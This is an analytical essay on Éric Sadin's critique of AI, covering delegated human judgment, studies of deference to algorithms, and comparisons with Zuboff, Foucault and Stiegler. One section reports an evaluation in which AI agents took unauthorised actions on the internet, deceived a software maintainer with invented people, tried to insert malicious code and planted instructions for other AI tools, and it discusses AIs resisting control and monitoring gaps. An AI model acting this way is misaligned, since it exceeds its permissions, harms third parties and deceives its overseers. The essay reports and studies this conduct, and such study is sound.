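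For Couldry and Mejias, colonising means taking something from people, whereas for Sadin it means converting them. Their frame applies to a woman in Nairobi whose phone sends data abroad, even if she has never heard of start-ups, while his applies to a French mayor who opens an incubator, whether or not any data leave the town. Theirs is closer to the word's historical meaning, since colonies lost wealth as well as beliefs, and it makes it easier to ask who profits. However, a company that copies my shopping history has not deprived me of it, as it would if it took my land, so the harm has to lie in what the company can then do to me.

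Sadin's version explains better why governments pay for the process, and it assigns blame at home. The essayist Irénée Regnauld warns in *La sommation technologique* (La Fabrique, 2026) that Europeans who denounce American technological "colonisation" come to believe the problem is elsewhere. The American vice-president J. D. Vance told the Paris AI summit of February 2025 that European rules must not hold the technology back, but Regnauld points out that Vance and his hosts disagreed less than it seemed. Macron had just announced 109 billion euros, mostly private money, for data centres in France. In a speech the year before, the prime minister Gabriel Attal had used the word "simplification" 24 times to describe bringing AI into public administration.

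This warning still partly applies to Sadin. He blames French politicians, but for importing a foreign doctrine, and he dismisses national differences as a "local tonality" laid over the same structure. French officials had their own reasons to like computers, which they had hoped since the 1950s would make administration more rational. Nor did France need Silicon Valley's example to charge for connection. In the 1980s the state telephone service put Minitel terminals into millions of homes, where people paid by the minute to book trains or flirt with strangers.

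The sixteenth-century French expression "voluntary servitude" may suit Sadin's argument better than "colonisation", because it describes something people could end by refusing, which is the remedy Sadin proposes. Étienne de La Boétie used it when he asked why people serve a tyrant who would fall if they stopped. CCCB's *Radical New Enlightenment to Combat the Silicolonization of the World* (2019), which announces a public conversation between Sadin and the philosopher Marina Garcés, mentions La Boétie. Negro finds Sadin's remedy weak. He writes that Sadin's call not to buy certain products, to which Sadin attaches political and even "civilisational" importance, addresses citizens as mere consumers. The remedy is also unavailable to a loan applicant, who has no product to refuse.

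### Technoliberalism

Technoliberalism is Sadin's name for an economic liberalism that uses data and automation to turn every part of life into a market opportunity. Negro quotes his formula for the data economy, "the integral economy of integral life". Donguy (2018), in *Éric Sadin, Softlove*, explains that nineteenth-century industry dealt with objects, while technoliberalism seeks to industrialise life itself. In an interview with the Argentine journalist Eduardo Febbro, published in Portuguese by the Brazilian Jesuit institute IHU Unisinos (2020), Sadin gave the example of L'Oréal's connected mirrors, which analyse the user's face and recommend a product or a rest in the mountains. A shop assistant has to wait for a customer to come in, but the mirror gives the company a chance to sell every morning, in a room where nobody used to sell anything. For Sadin, this means that liberalism no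 longer meets any barrier.

Neoliberals also want markets to reach further into life, but they justify this by arguing that planners know too little. Friedrich Hayek, one of their leading thinkers, argued in 1945 that no central authority could gather all the scattered knowledge that people use when they buy and sell. He concluded that society should let individuals choose and let prices coordinate their choices. A technoliberal company claims to have gathered much of this knowledge, including some that individuals lack, and it suggests what they should choose. L'Oréal's customers, for example, learn from the mirror what they want, which customers in Hayek's account already know.

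The two doctrines also differ over the state, though less clearly. Many neoliberals wanted a strong state to set up competition and enforce its rules. D'Addario quotes Sadin as saying that "ultraliberals" see automation as a historic opportunity to reduce the state's powers. But the politicians Sadin describes pay for incubators and award labels, so the state takes on some new tasks even as it withdraws from others. Sadin attributes this to "social-liberal" leaders who carry out the ultraliberals' programme without meaning to.

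The better-known term, "surveillance capitalism", comes from the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff, author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She describes how a company collects more data about its users than it needs to run its service, uses the surplus to predict what they will do, and sells the predictions to other businesses, above all advertisers. The company also learns to nudge people towards the predicted behaviour, because this makes its predictions more reliable.

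D'Addario quotes Sadin accusing privacy campaigners of selfishness for caring only about their personal data. But Sadin's claim that influence has replaced control does not separate him from Zuboff, who treats monitoring and influence as parts of one business. They differ over what counts as wrong. Suppose parents pay a monthly fee for a cot that records their baby's sleep and advises them when to put her down, and the company uses the recordings only to improve the advice. Zuboff would call this ordinary capitalism, because nobody sells predictions about the family. Sadin would still call it technoliberalism, because a company has found a market in a moment that parents used to handle by listening and guessing.

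Sadin's term "technoliberalism" therefore covers chatbot subscriptions, which Zuboff's term fits badly unless the company also sells what it learns. But the breadth of his term makes it vague. A baker who opens at five in the morning has also turned a new part of life into a market opportunity. Sadin's definition excludes the baker only if it requires automated advice as well as a market, and he often mentions only the market. Zuboff's narrower idea also gives legislators something to prohibit, the trade in predictions, whereas it is hard to imagine a law against technoliberalism.

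### Radical antihumanism

Sadin argues that people want a machine's advice about a baby or a face because Silicon Valley has taught them to think of themselves as defective. In a passage of the 2016 book that Sutherland translates, he writes that the data-driven society rests on the premise of "a fundamental human deficiency", which the growing powers of AI will make up for. Silicon Valley treats our hesitations, doubts and errors of judgment as faults to repair, whereas Sadin thinks they are part of what makes us free. Radical antihumanism is his term for the premise that humans are deficient, together with the conclusion that machines should therefore take over.

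Sadin finds the purest form of antihumanism in transhumanism, the movement that hopes to overcome the limits of the human body and mind by technical means. Transhumanists, he told Febbro, think that God left creation unfinished and full of defects, and that humans are the worst of them. In the 2018 book, as D'Addario quotes it, he adds a motive among the wider public, who expect processors to free them from the burden of constantly having to take a position and answer for it. If he is right, antihumanism appeals to people because they are tired of this responsibility.

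Sadin hardly acknowledges that the premise of human deficiency is partly true. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a test at an insurance company in which several underwriters, the employees who price risks, set premiums for the same cases. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent. One customer might therefore pay 9,500 dollars and another, with an identical risk, 16,700. Sadin praises the plurality of human judgments, but here it disadvantages the customer who is charged more.

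Yet this result does not show that the company should replace its underwriters. It could have two of them price each case separately and take the average, or have them all answer the same list of questions before setting a price. Kahneman and his co-authors recommend such methods alongside algorithms. A tool can make up for a human deficiency without implying contempt for people, as spectacles do. Sadin should object to the step from "people make this kind of mistake" to "people should not decide", which many who build AI systems do not take. Sutherland cites the scholar Nandita Biswas Mellamphy, who notes that people often defend automation in the name of human autonomy and human oversight.

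Sadin can reply that the industry's plans matter more than its manners. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines the general intelligence it hopes to build as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is an open ambition to surpass people at their jobs, though not a claim that people are worthless or should obey.

He also gave Febbro a second account of antihumanism, based on AI's effects. AI dehumanizes us, he said, because it limits our ability to assess a situation and choose freely. This can happen even when nobody involved believes that humans are deficient. The supermarket that bought headsets for its warehouse, for example, may have wanted only to save on wages. Conversely, a company with a low view of humanity may sell a product that doesn't interfere with its users' judgment. Evidence for one account is therefore not evidence for the other,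 but Sadin treats it as if it were.

### The other antihumanism

Sadin's use of "antihumanism" can mislead readers who know the word's earlier meaning in French philosophy. In *The Order of Things* (1966), Foucault argued that "man", as both the knower of the world and the object of the human sciences, was a recent invention, dating from about the nineteenth century. He thought that a change in the organisation of knowledge had produced this figure, and that another might erase it like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. In a 1964 essay, the Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser attributed a "theoretical antihumanism" to Marx. He meant that to explain a society one has to start from how it organises production and the places this gives to people, rather than from human nature.

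Foucault's and Althusser's arguments were both about explanation. Neither thought that people judge badly and should let a better judge take over. A follower of Althusser can consistently oppose credit scoring, and would probably start with the question of who owns the bank. The engineers Sadin attacks, by contrast, have a firm idea of the human being as a processor of information with a high error rate, which makes them humanists in the sense that Althusser rejected.

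In *L'Humanité augmentée*, Sadin writes that Foucault's "death of Man" has come about in another way half a century later, through systems that people built to increase their own capacities and that now undo their supremacy. This conflates two different losses, since Foucault predicted that a concept would disappear, while Sadin fears that people will lose power. The concept could disappear without people losing power, just as the planets carried on as before when astronomers gave up the celestial spheres. Sutherland remarks that Foucault was happy to bet on the death of man, whereas Sadin mourns it. This difference reflects a dispute over whether there are innate human faculties to mourn.

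### Boasts, alliances and turning points

Sutherland's strongest complaint about evidence is that Sadin takes the industry's boasts at face value. IBM's Watson shows the risk of doing so. By Sadin's account of 2016, some insurers already preferred it to doctors. But MD Anderson, a large cancer hospital in Texas, had by then spent about 62 million dollars on a Watson project, which it shelved without using it to treat patients. IBM sold most of its health data business in 2022. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's advertising claims with alarm instead of delight.

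Sadin can be defended on two grounds. First, people can grant a system the kind of authority he is concerned with because of what its makers claim, before its performance justifies it. A hospital that spends 62 million dollars on a system expects to take its output seriously. Second, the technology can now do much of what was advertised. Regnauld, who is not sympathetic to the industry, writes that critics who rely on the claim that these systems do not work are already out of the debate. Sadin never relied on that claim, and his books have aged better as a result. But he was lucky as well as far-sighted, since he was right about 2026 because he believed the industry's publicity in 2016.

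Sutherland also objects that Sadin attributes a single purpose to rival firms. In the 2018 book, Sadin describes an "implacable alliance" of industry, politicians, much of the academic world and various interest groups, all working to rapidly eradicate our founding principles. Sutherland finds this hard to reconcile with companies that try to ruin one another. Pizarro Contreras, though sympathetic to Sadin, thinks technology often develops without any conscious programme, as people solve narrow problems and their solutions combine into something nobody expected. Ifri (2025), a French institute of international relations, supports a milder version of Sadin's claim, in which the technology elite share a habit of mind but not necessarily a plan. It describes "technosolutionism", the habit of offering technical solutions to complex social problems, as common ground for most of that elite.

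His third objection concerns the number of historic ruptures Sadin identifies. In his books and interviews, Sadin dates the decisive change to the early 1990s, to the iPhone of 2007, to about 2010, and to the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. A long process can have several stages, so these dates are a problem only if each stage is presented as the first of its kind. Sadin told Febbro in 2020 that systems with the power to command had appeared for the first time in the history of technique, although he had traced that power to wartime gunnery in his own 2018 book. Automatic traffic lights, which have signalled drivers to stop since the 1920s, are another early example.

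In 2014–2015, before the book on Silicon Valley, Le Texier judged Sadin more declamatory than argumentative and added that his books often resemble science-fiction essays. Sadin had just published a novel, *Softlove*, narrated by a digital assistant in love with the woman it looks after, and according to Donguy he had run two provincial theatres when he was young. Le Texier's criticism also applies to the later books. Negro finds the diagnosis in the Silicon Valley book repeated almost like a mantra. In the extract, Sadin calls the red cockerel in La French Tech's logo stiff and ungainly, and wonders whether it is a subconscious confession that France cannot compete with the American eagle. The passage is funny, but the logo's design is evidence only about its designer.

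Sutherland is more lenient about the style than about the argument. He thinks that academics who accuse such writers of ignoring the facts are often defending their own territory, and he credits Sadin with avoiding the wild metaphysics of Jean Baudrillard and Paul Virilio. The accusation still matters where Sadin makes claims about causes. If he says that a doctrine from California persuaded French officials, he needs to show officials who changed their minds, and Fournier's remark in *Libération* is about the closest the extract comes to doing so.

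### The quarrel over "technofascism"

Sutherland's article, which deals with the books from 2013 to 2018, objects that Sadin imagines a single purpose. By 2025 Sadin had a better answer, because he described to Libération a coalition of technology companies, politicians, organisations and individual users. AI can spread because a hospital wants to cut costs and a patient wants a quick answer, even if they share no philosophy and don't know about each other. The coalition meets Sutherland's objection fairly well, but it also makes the "spirit" of Silicon Valley less necessary, since cost and convenience now explain much of what Sadin once attributed to missionaries.

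Sadin presented the coalition as an alternative to "technofascism". Durand Folco writes in *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme* that the word caught on after Silicon Valley's leaders drew close to Donald Trump's new administration. Sadin finds it simplistic because, he told Libération, fascism is a century old and means authoritarian rule and the imposition of a single order, which has nothing to do with what is happening now. He thought it childish to point at the big bad wolves of tech.

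French writers who use the word understand fascism differently. Regnauld, whose first chapter is about "technofascism, French style", opens his book with a passage from the American historian Robert Paxton, who compares fascist regimes to a glue made of two products, fascist dynamism and conservative order, held together by a shared hatred of liberalism and a willingness to use any means against common enemies. On Paxton's view fascism was itself a coalition, so Sadin cannot rule out fascism by showing that there is a coalition. Hadjadji and Tesquet (2026), in *L'avenir du technofascisme*, similarly hold that the reactionaries and technologists around Trump share no principles, only designated enemies such as democratic institutions and international law. Regnauld adds that the authoritarian current in tech is one ideological current among several.

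Others accept the charge of fascism but disagree about its causes or form. *El auge de los tecnotiranos* (2026), from the Spanish foundation FUHEM, says that Silicon Valley largely backed Trump out of opportunism, appeasement or fear, which is close to Sadin's talk of interests. It also traces a turn to fascism to an older local culture of racial hierarchy, jingoism and utopian dreams of war. The artist Grégory Chatonsky, in *Du technofascisme au vectofascisme*, finds the term "technofascism" inadequate because politics no longer works through masses, and proposes "vectofascism" instead.

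Sadin has compared digital assistants with the Third Reich, which weakens his protest that other people are simplistic. Negro reports that the 2016 book takes Hannah Arendt's idea that totalitarian rule neutralises people's spontaneity and applies it to Silicon Valley. Donguy found that the same book also borrows from Arendt the Nazi boast that the only private individual left in Germany was somebody asleep.

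To a large extent the two sides are explaining different things. A pupil who has ChatGPT write her essay is not taking part in fascism, and Sadin's coalition accounts for her quite well. It accounts less well for another of Regnauld's examples, the American immigration agents who use facial recognition on their phones to identify people in the street. Sadin's coalition includes the people whose lives AI makes easier, but not those on whom others use it. The people the agents identify did not ask for the system and gain no convenience from it.

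## Delegated judgment or autonomous goals as the source of danger

Sadin thinks AI harms people by leading them to stop judging for themselves, whether it spreads because of a Californian doctrine or because it saves them trouble. One can assemble this argument from his books, articles and interviews, though he does not set it out step by step.

1. People can answer for what they do, and govern themselves together, only if they judge freely.
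2. AI systems increasingly supply a verdict where a person used to form one.
3. People and institutions follow these verdicts.
4. People who stop judging lose the ability to judge.
5. People therefore lose their freedom, even though no machine wants anything.

In his February 2018 article, Sadin treated the free exercise of judgment as a founding principle of our law and politics. He quoted Hannah Arendt, who considered judgment the most political of our mental abilities and thought it could prevent catastrophes at crucial moments. In the 2019 interview with Franc-Maçonnerie Magazine, he defined politics as a commitment to uncertain choices, with the conflict and deliberation they require. Courts link judgment to responsibility when they punish a driver who chose to speed but not one who had a stroke at the wheel.

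Arendt's best-known case of failed judgment is Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. At his trial, he struck her as a man who had not thought about what he was doing. If people can surrender their judgment to a superior or a party, Sadin has to explain why it is worse to surrender it to software. He argues that the industry releases new systems so fast that it destroys the time people need for understanding and reflection, and so destroys politics. This may explain why parliaments lag behind, but it does not explain why a clerk who has time to reflect still approves what the software recommends.

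Pizarro Contreras also finds that Sadin defends human autonomy without defining it precisely, and never reconciles it with the love of ease that, by Sadin's own account, leads people to give it up. Someone who lets an app choose his dinner has still made a choice. He remains free as long as he can take the decision back later, which means he must still know how to choose and nobody must stop him.

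Those two conditions can fail separately. A loan officer whose bank has switched to software may still judge borrowers very well, but she no longer has the power to decide. When a bank or an employer takes a decision away from someone, Sadin therefore does not need to claim that unused judgment declines. He does need that claim for people who gave up a task themselves, because otherwise they could take it up again.

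### Machines with aims of their own

Many AI researchers fear instead that an AI will pursue goals its makers did not intend. Developers shape a modern system's goals by rewarding good results in training rather than by programming the goals directly, so it may learn to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch the system off, so a capable system might resist control without any malice. Pizarro Contreras notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of an AI that takes power goes far beyond anything Sadin predicts. Some of the behaviour that worries these researchers has now appeared in tests. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an evaluation in July 2026 in which seven models made 122 attempts at a hacking challenge. In 10 of these runs,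 AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and, without being told to deceive anyone, invented several people to press a maintainer into approving it.

The agents were still trying to solve the challenge AISI had set, so the incident is better evidence that agents use unintended methods than that they pursue unintended goals. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI found no resulting harm, and could not tell to what extent the agent thought the exercise was fictional. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's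 GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

Sadin's danger and this one can each exist without the other. If engineers made every AI perfectly obedient, clerks could still sign whatever the software recommended. But each danger can make the other worse. Human judgment stopped the attack on the software project when the maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected malicious code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The agent also tried to plant instructions where other people's AI coding tools might find and follow them. A maintainer who had left all code review to such a tool would have been an easier target.

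AISI had also become less vigilant. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit this decision quickly enough as the models improved. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the case with similar incidents at AI companies. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he says.

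No team can read everything that thousands of agents do, and AISI combined automated scanning of its records with expert analysis. Automating more of this monitoring may make rogue agents easier to detect, but it also makes people depend on more judgments they did not make themselves.

### Do people follow the verdict?

Psychologists used to worry that people trust algorithms too little, the opposite of what Sadin describes. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even though the model outperformed human forecasters. People lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. They called this "algorithm aversion". The finding contradicts Ellul's remark that particular errors do not shake our trust in computers.

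Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported "algorithm appreciation". In one experiment, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their guess. They moved about 45 per cent of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, but only 30 per cent if they thought the same advice came from other people. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail.

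Chatbots also explain their answers, which may make a bad answer harder to reject. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with seven puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five. Of the 359 participants in the first experiment, a third worked alone and the rest could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

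People who worked alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5 per cent when it was set to answer incorrectly. They consulted it on about half the puzzles and adopted its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. They were also more confident than those who worked alone, although about half the advice was bad.

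Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", and distinguish it from handing a limited task to a tool such as a calculator. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks, describes users who defer to an output as a judgment instead of evaluating it as a claim. This is very close to what Sadin means by aletheic power.

The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the surrender, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that tempts people anyway. People who worked alone missed 54 per cent of the puzzles. Of every 100 people who received a wrong answer from the chatbot, about 80 adopted it. If they would otherwise have done about as well as those who worked alone, about 54 of the 100 would have been wrong without it. The chatbot therefore misled roughly 26, which is still about a quarter.

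Participants also had some reason to trust a chatbot that normally solves such puzzles, and they had little to lose. In a third experiment, some of them earned 20 cents and a place in a lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, while people without these incentives rejected 20.0 per cent. Deference therefore depends partly on conditions that an employer could change, though even the paid participants followed most of the bad advice they asked for. Shaw and Nave add that deference can be rational, since a statistically better system may deserve it.

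AI advice may also reduce doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports the effect in its title even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. This supports Sadin's fear for the "persistence of doubt", though someone who receives good advice has less reason to say "I don't know".

Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, the accuracy of the most experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, and that of the least experienced from 79.7 to 19.8 per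 cent. Real systems make far fewer mistakes, however, and no patient depended on these ratings.

Another experiment in Sánchez's review complicates Sadin's argument. The same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. This suggests that people defer to advice in general, and no more readily when it comes from a machine.

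Doctors can also defer too little. In a trial, 50 physicians worked through complicated written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent for physicians with access and 74 per cent for those without. GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on its own. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that some physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Another possibility, according to Sánchez, is that a doctor can quickly check a spot that software has marked on an image, but checking a whole diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

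People may behave differently in their own lives than in such tests. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that might distort users' picture of reality, lead them to values that were not their own, or make them act against their values. In one pattern, a user asks for a complete message to a partner and appears to send it word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people discussed relationships or how to live.

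The researchers saw only what people typed, so they could seldom tell what happened afterwards. The low rate still counts against Sadin's picture of a whole population that has handed over its judgment. But the rate rose over time, and users rated conversations with more potential for harm more favourably than others. This fits his old claim that people find delegating pleasant, and the ratings give a company that follows them a reason to supply more such conversations.

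### Does unused judgment wither?

If people come to rely on a machine, they may lose the skill it replaces, a loss Bernard Stiegler calls proletarianisation. Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software came into routine use. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

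This is a large drop for a test that prevents cancer. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed, and other things may have changed at the hospitals over the same months. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

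A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was measurably better or worse at the end than at the start.

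Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the software and perhaps never came to rely on it. The less experienced ones did benefit and still showed no decline afterwards, though some performed very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. The Polish result is still a reason for hospitals to test their doctors without AI from time to time, but it does not establish that people lose judgment they don't use, let alone that they never recover it.

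Neither study bears on Sadin's fear for schoolchildren. The doctors had learned to find polyps before the software arrived. A pupil who has always had ChatGPT write her essays may never learn to write one, which is a different problem from losing a skill and probably harder to fix.

### A machine that judges better

Sadin's argument is hardest to defend where the machine performs better than people, as GPT-4 did on the written cases. Suppose an AI system correctly diagnoses 80 per cent of emergency cases, while physicians working without it correctly diagnose 47 per cent.

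A hospital that rejected such a system to protect its doctors' judgment would misdiagnose 33 more patients in every hundred, and few patients would want that. But replacing many people's judgment with one system's also changes how errors are distributed, even if accuracy stays the same.

Suppose 100 hospitals each receive a patient with the same illness and symptoms, and that any diagnosis has an 80 per cent chance of being right. If 100 doctors judge independently, we can expect about 20 errors. If all the hospitals use one system that always gives the same answer to the same symptoms, we can also expect 20 errors on average, but there is a one-in-five chance that all 100 patients get the wrong diagnosis and a four-in-five chance that none do.

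The standard deviation measures how far the number of errors typically strays from its average. For *n* judges who each err with probability *q*, it is

σ = √( *n* × *q* × (1 − *q*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ] )

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two judges. For independent doctors ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is 4, so the number of errors will usually lie between 12 and 28. For the shared system ρ is 1 and the standard deviation is 40. Real doctors fall somewhere in between, since they learn from the same textbooks. A correlation of 0.1 gives a standard deviation of about 13.

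A second opinion helps a patient less when both hospitals use the same system. Two doctors who are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of each other, are both wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. A shared system with the same error rate gives the patient the same answer twice, so both opinions are wrong 20 per cent of the time.

A second opinion would not make physicians who are right only 47 per cent of the time as accurate as the machine. Two of them, judging independently, are both wrong in 28 per cent of cases, which is still a higher error rate than the machine's alone. A hospital would do better to use the machine and keep some independent judges who can notice when it fails.

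Without independent checks, a failure can go unnoticed for a long time. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez reports that researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alarms were false. Doctors who used it saw one alarm at a time, so none of them could see the pattern.

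### What remains if the machine is right

Even an accurate, well-supervised system would leave some decisions open. A man with slow-growing prostate cancer may have to choose between an operation that could make him incontinent and years of check-ups with the cancer still in his body. If a system gave him the exact odds of each outcome, he would still have to decide which risk he preferred.

Now suppose the system can also predict which choice he will regret less. Sadin would say the man should decide for himself, but his writings give little reason for this beyond the dignity of judgment. John Stuart Mill, whose utilitarianism Sadin blames for our passion for the practical, gives a better reason in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", whether or not it is the best in itself. The man may therefore consider the prediction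 and still choose the operation.

Mill's reason applies to a person's own life. A doctor has no similar right to make her own mistakes with a patient's body, nor does a clerk with an applicant's loan. The objection from autonomy is therefore weak in hospitals and banks, where many of Sadin's examples are set. It is strongest for choices about diet, love or work, which belong mostly to Sadin's incentive level, where people can still ignore the machine.

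The patient and the borrower have a different claim, which is to reasons and to someone who will answer for the result. An ethicist whom Sánchez cites recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected an AI system's advice, and that they give a reason beyond the advice itself. A doctor could meet this standard while following the machine nearly every time, for instance by pointing to its record with similar patients. She would still be using judgment, though more about the system than about the illness. Sadin leaves little room for this kind of judgment, because he tends to assume that people who follow a machine have stopped thinking.

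Accurate predictions settle less in politics than anywhere else. Even if a town could predict exactly how a new road would affect traffic, house prices and the local wood, its residents would still disagree about how much the wood mattered. Those who lose the vote have some reason to accept the result, because they had a say in it. If a wise machine decided for the residents, they might get a better road, but they would have no say in the decision.

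### The dispute of November 2026

AI company leaders argued publicly in November 2026 about handing decisions to AI. On 25 November, the Axios article *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

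Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction works well for the car, whose passenger has chosen where to go, but less well for lending. Each loan application is a task, but a lender that automates all of them also influences who in a town can buy a house, without anyone having to announce a transfer of power. Some AI researchers describe a similar process on a much larger scale as gradual disempowerment. Wang and Altman's position does not rule it out, since the human in charge may approve whatever the software recommends.

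## Technology as remedy and poison: the comparison with Stiegler and Alombert

People used tools to do part of their thinking long before software could assess a loan or write an essay. A shopping list saves them from having to remember what to buy, and nobody regards it as a loss of freedom. The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) built a theory on such cases, arguing that every technology is both a remedy and a poison. He called technology a *pharmakon*, a Greek word that means both. Anne Alombert, who teaches philosophy at Université Paris 8 and has written a book on Stiegler, now applies his "pharmacological" approach to generative AI.

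Suppose a sixteen-year-old has to write an essay on whether it is ever right to lie. She types the question into a chatbot, copies out the answer and gets a good mark. Sadin, Stiegler and Alombert would all expect her to lose something by this, but they disagree about what she was like before she had the chatbot and what her school should do.

### The king who refused writing

Alombert, in *L’intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, returns to a story in Plato's *Phaedrus*. The Egyptian god Theuth presents his invention, writing, to King Thamus as a *pharmakon* for memory and wisdom. He has a good case, since people remember inaccurately and their memories die with them. Thamus answers that people who rely on written marks will stop exercising their memory, repeat what they have not understood, and look wise without being so. Alombert connects this with the sophists, teachers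 of rhetoric whom Plato accused of selling persuasive speeches for either side of a question.

The dialogue even has a kind of pupil, Phaedrus, who arrives with a speech by the orator Lysias hidden under his cloak. He hopes to practise reciting it from memory, but Socrates makes him take out the scroll. Socrates later complains that a written text cannot answer questions, because its words stay the same whoever asks. This complaint doesn't apply to a chatbot, since the girl with the essay can ask it what a sentence means or tell it that she disagrees. But the chatbot also composes the thoughts, while writing only stored thoughts that somebody still had to compose.

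Jacques Derrida made the word *pharmakon* famous in his essay "Plato's Pharmacy" (1968). Translators usually pick "remedy" in one passage and "poison" in another, which hides Plato's use of a single word for both. Derrida suggested "drug" instead. He also noticed that Plato treats living memory as pure and writing as an outside aid, yet has Socrates describe the best speech as *written* in the learner's soul. Socrates cannot describe inner memory without using the language of writing, the aid that supposedly threatens it. Derrida concluded that all memory involves signs and marks, so there was never a pure memory for writing to corrupt.

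That is a lot to conclude from a metaphor, since Plato may have used it only because he had no better word. Stiegler, whose thesis Derrida supervised, gave the idea firmer support from the history of tools.

### No human before tools

Stiegler discovered philosophy in prison, where he served five years for armed robbery. In the first volume of *Technics and Time* (1994), he retells another of Plato's myths. The gods ask Epimetheus to give each animal a quality that will help it survive. He hands out fur, claws and speed, and has nothing left for humans. His brother Prometheus then steals fire and technical skill for them. Stiegler takes this to mean that humans have no natural quality that would make them complete without technique.

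Stiegler found evidence in the work of the prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan, who argued that stone tools and the human brain developed together. A stone tool also preserves knowledge that genes do not carry and that survives its maker's death. Someone who picks up a flint blade can learn from its shape how the maker struck it. Stiegler thought that people become who they are by taking in what earlier generations have left in tools, books and recordings.

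In *Pharmacologie de l’ « intelligence artificielle »* (2025), Alombert quotes his view that the mind is rooted in the brain but also depends on symbols that people share and store outside it. She puts this more bluntly in *Aux miroirs de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (2026), a conversation with Henri Verdier, a former French ambassador for digital affairs, and the entrepreneur Philippe Lemoine. She says there is no purely human intelligence, because intelligence has always been artificial, "from knapped flint to ChatGPT".

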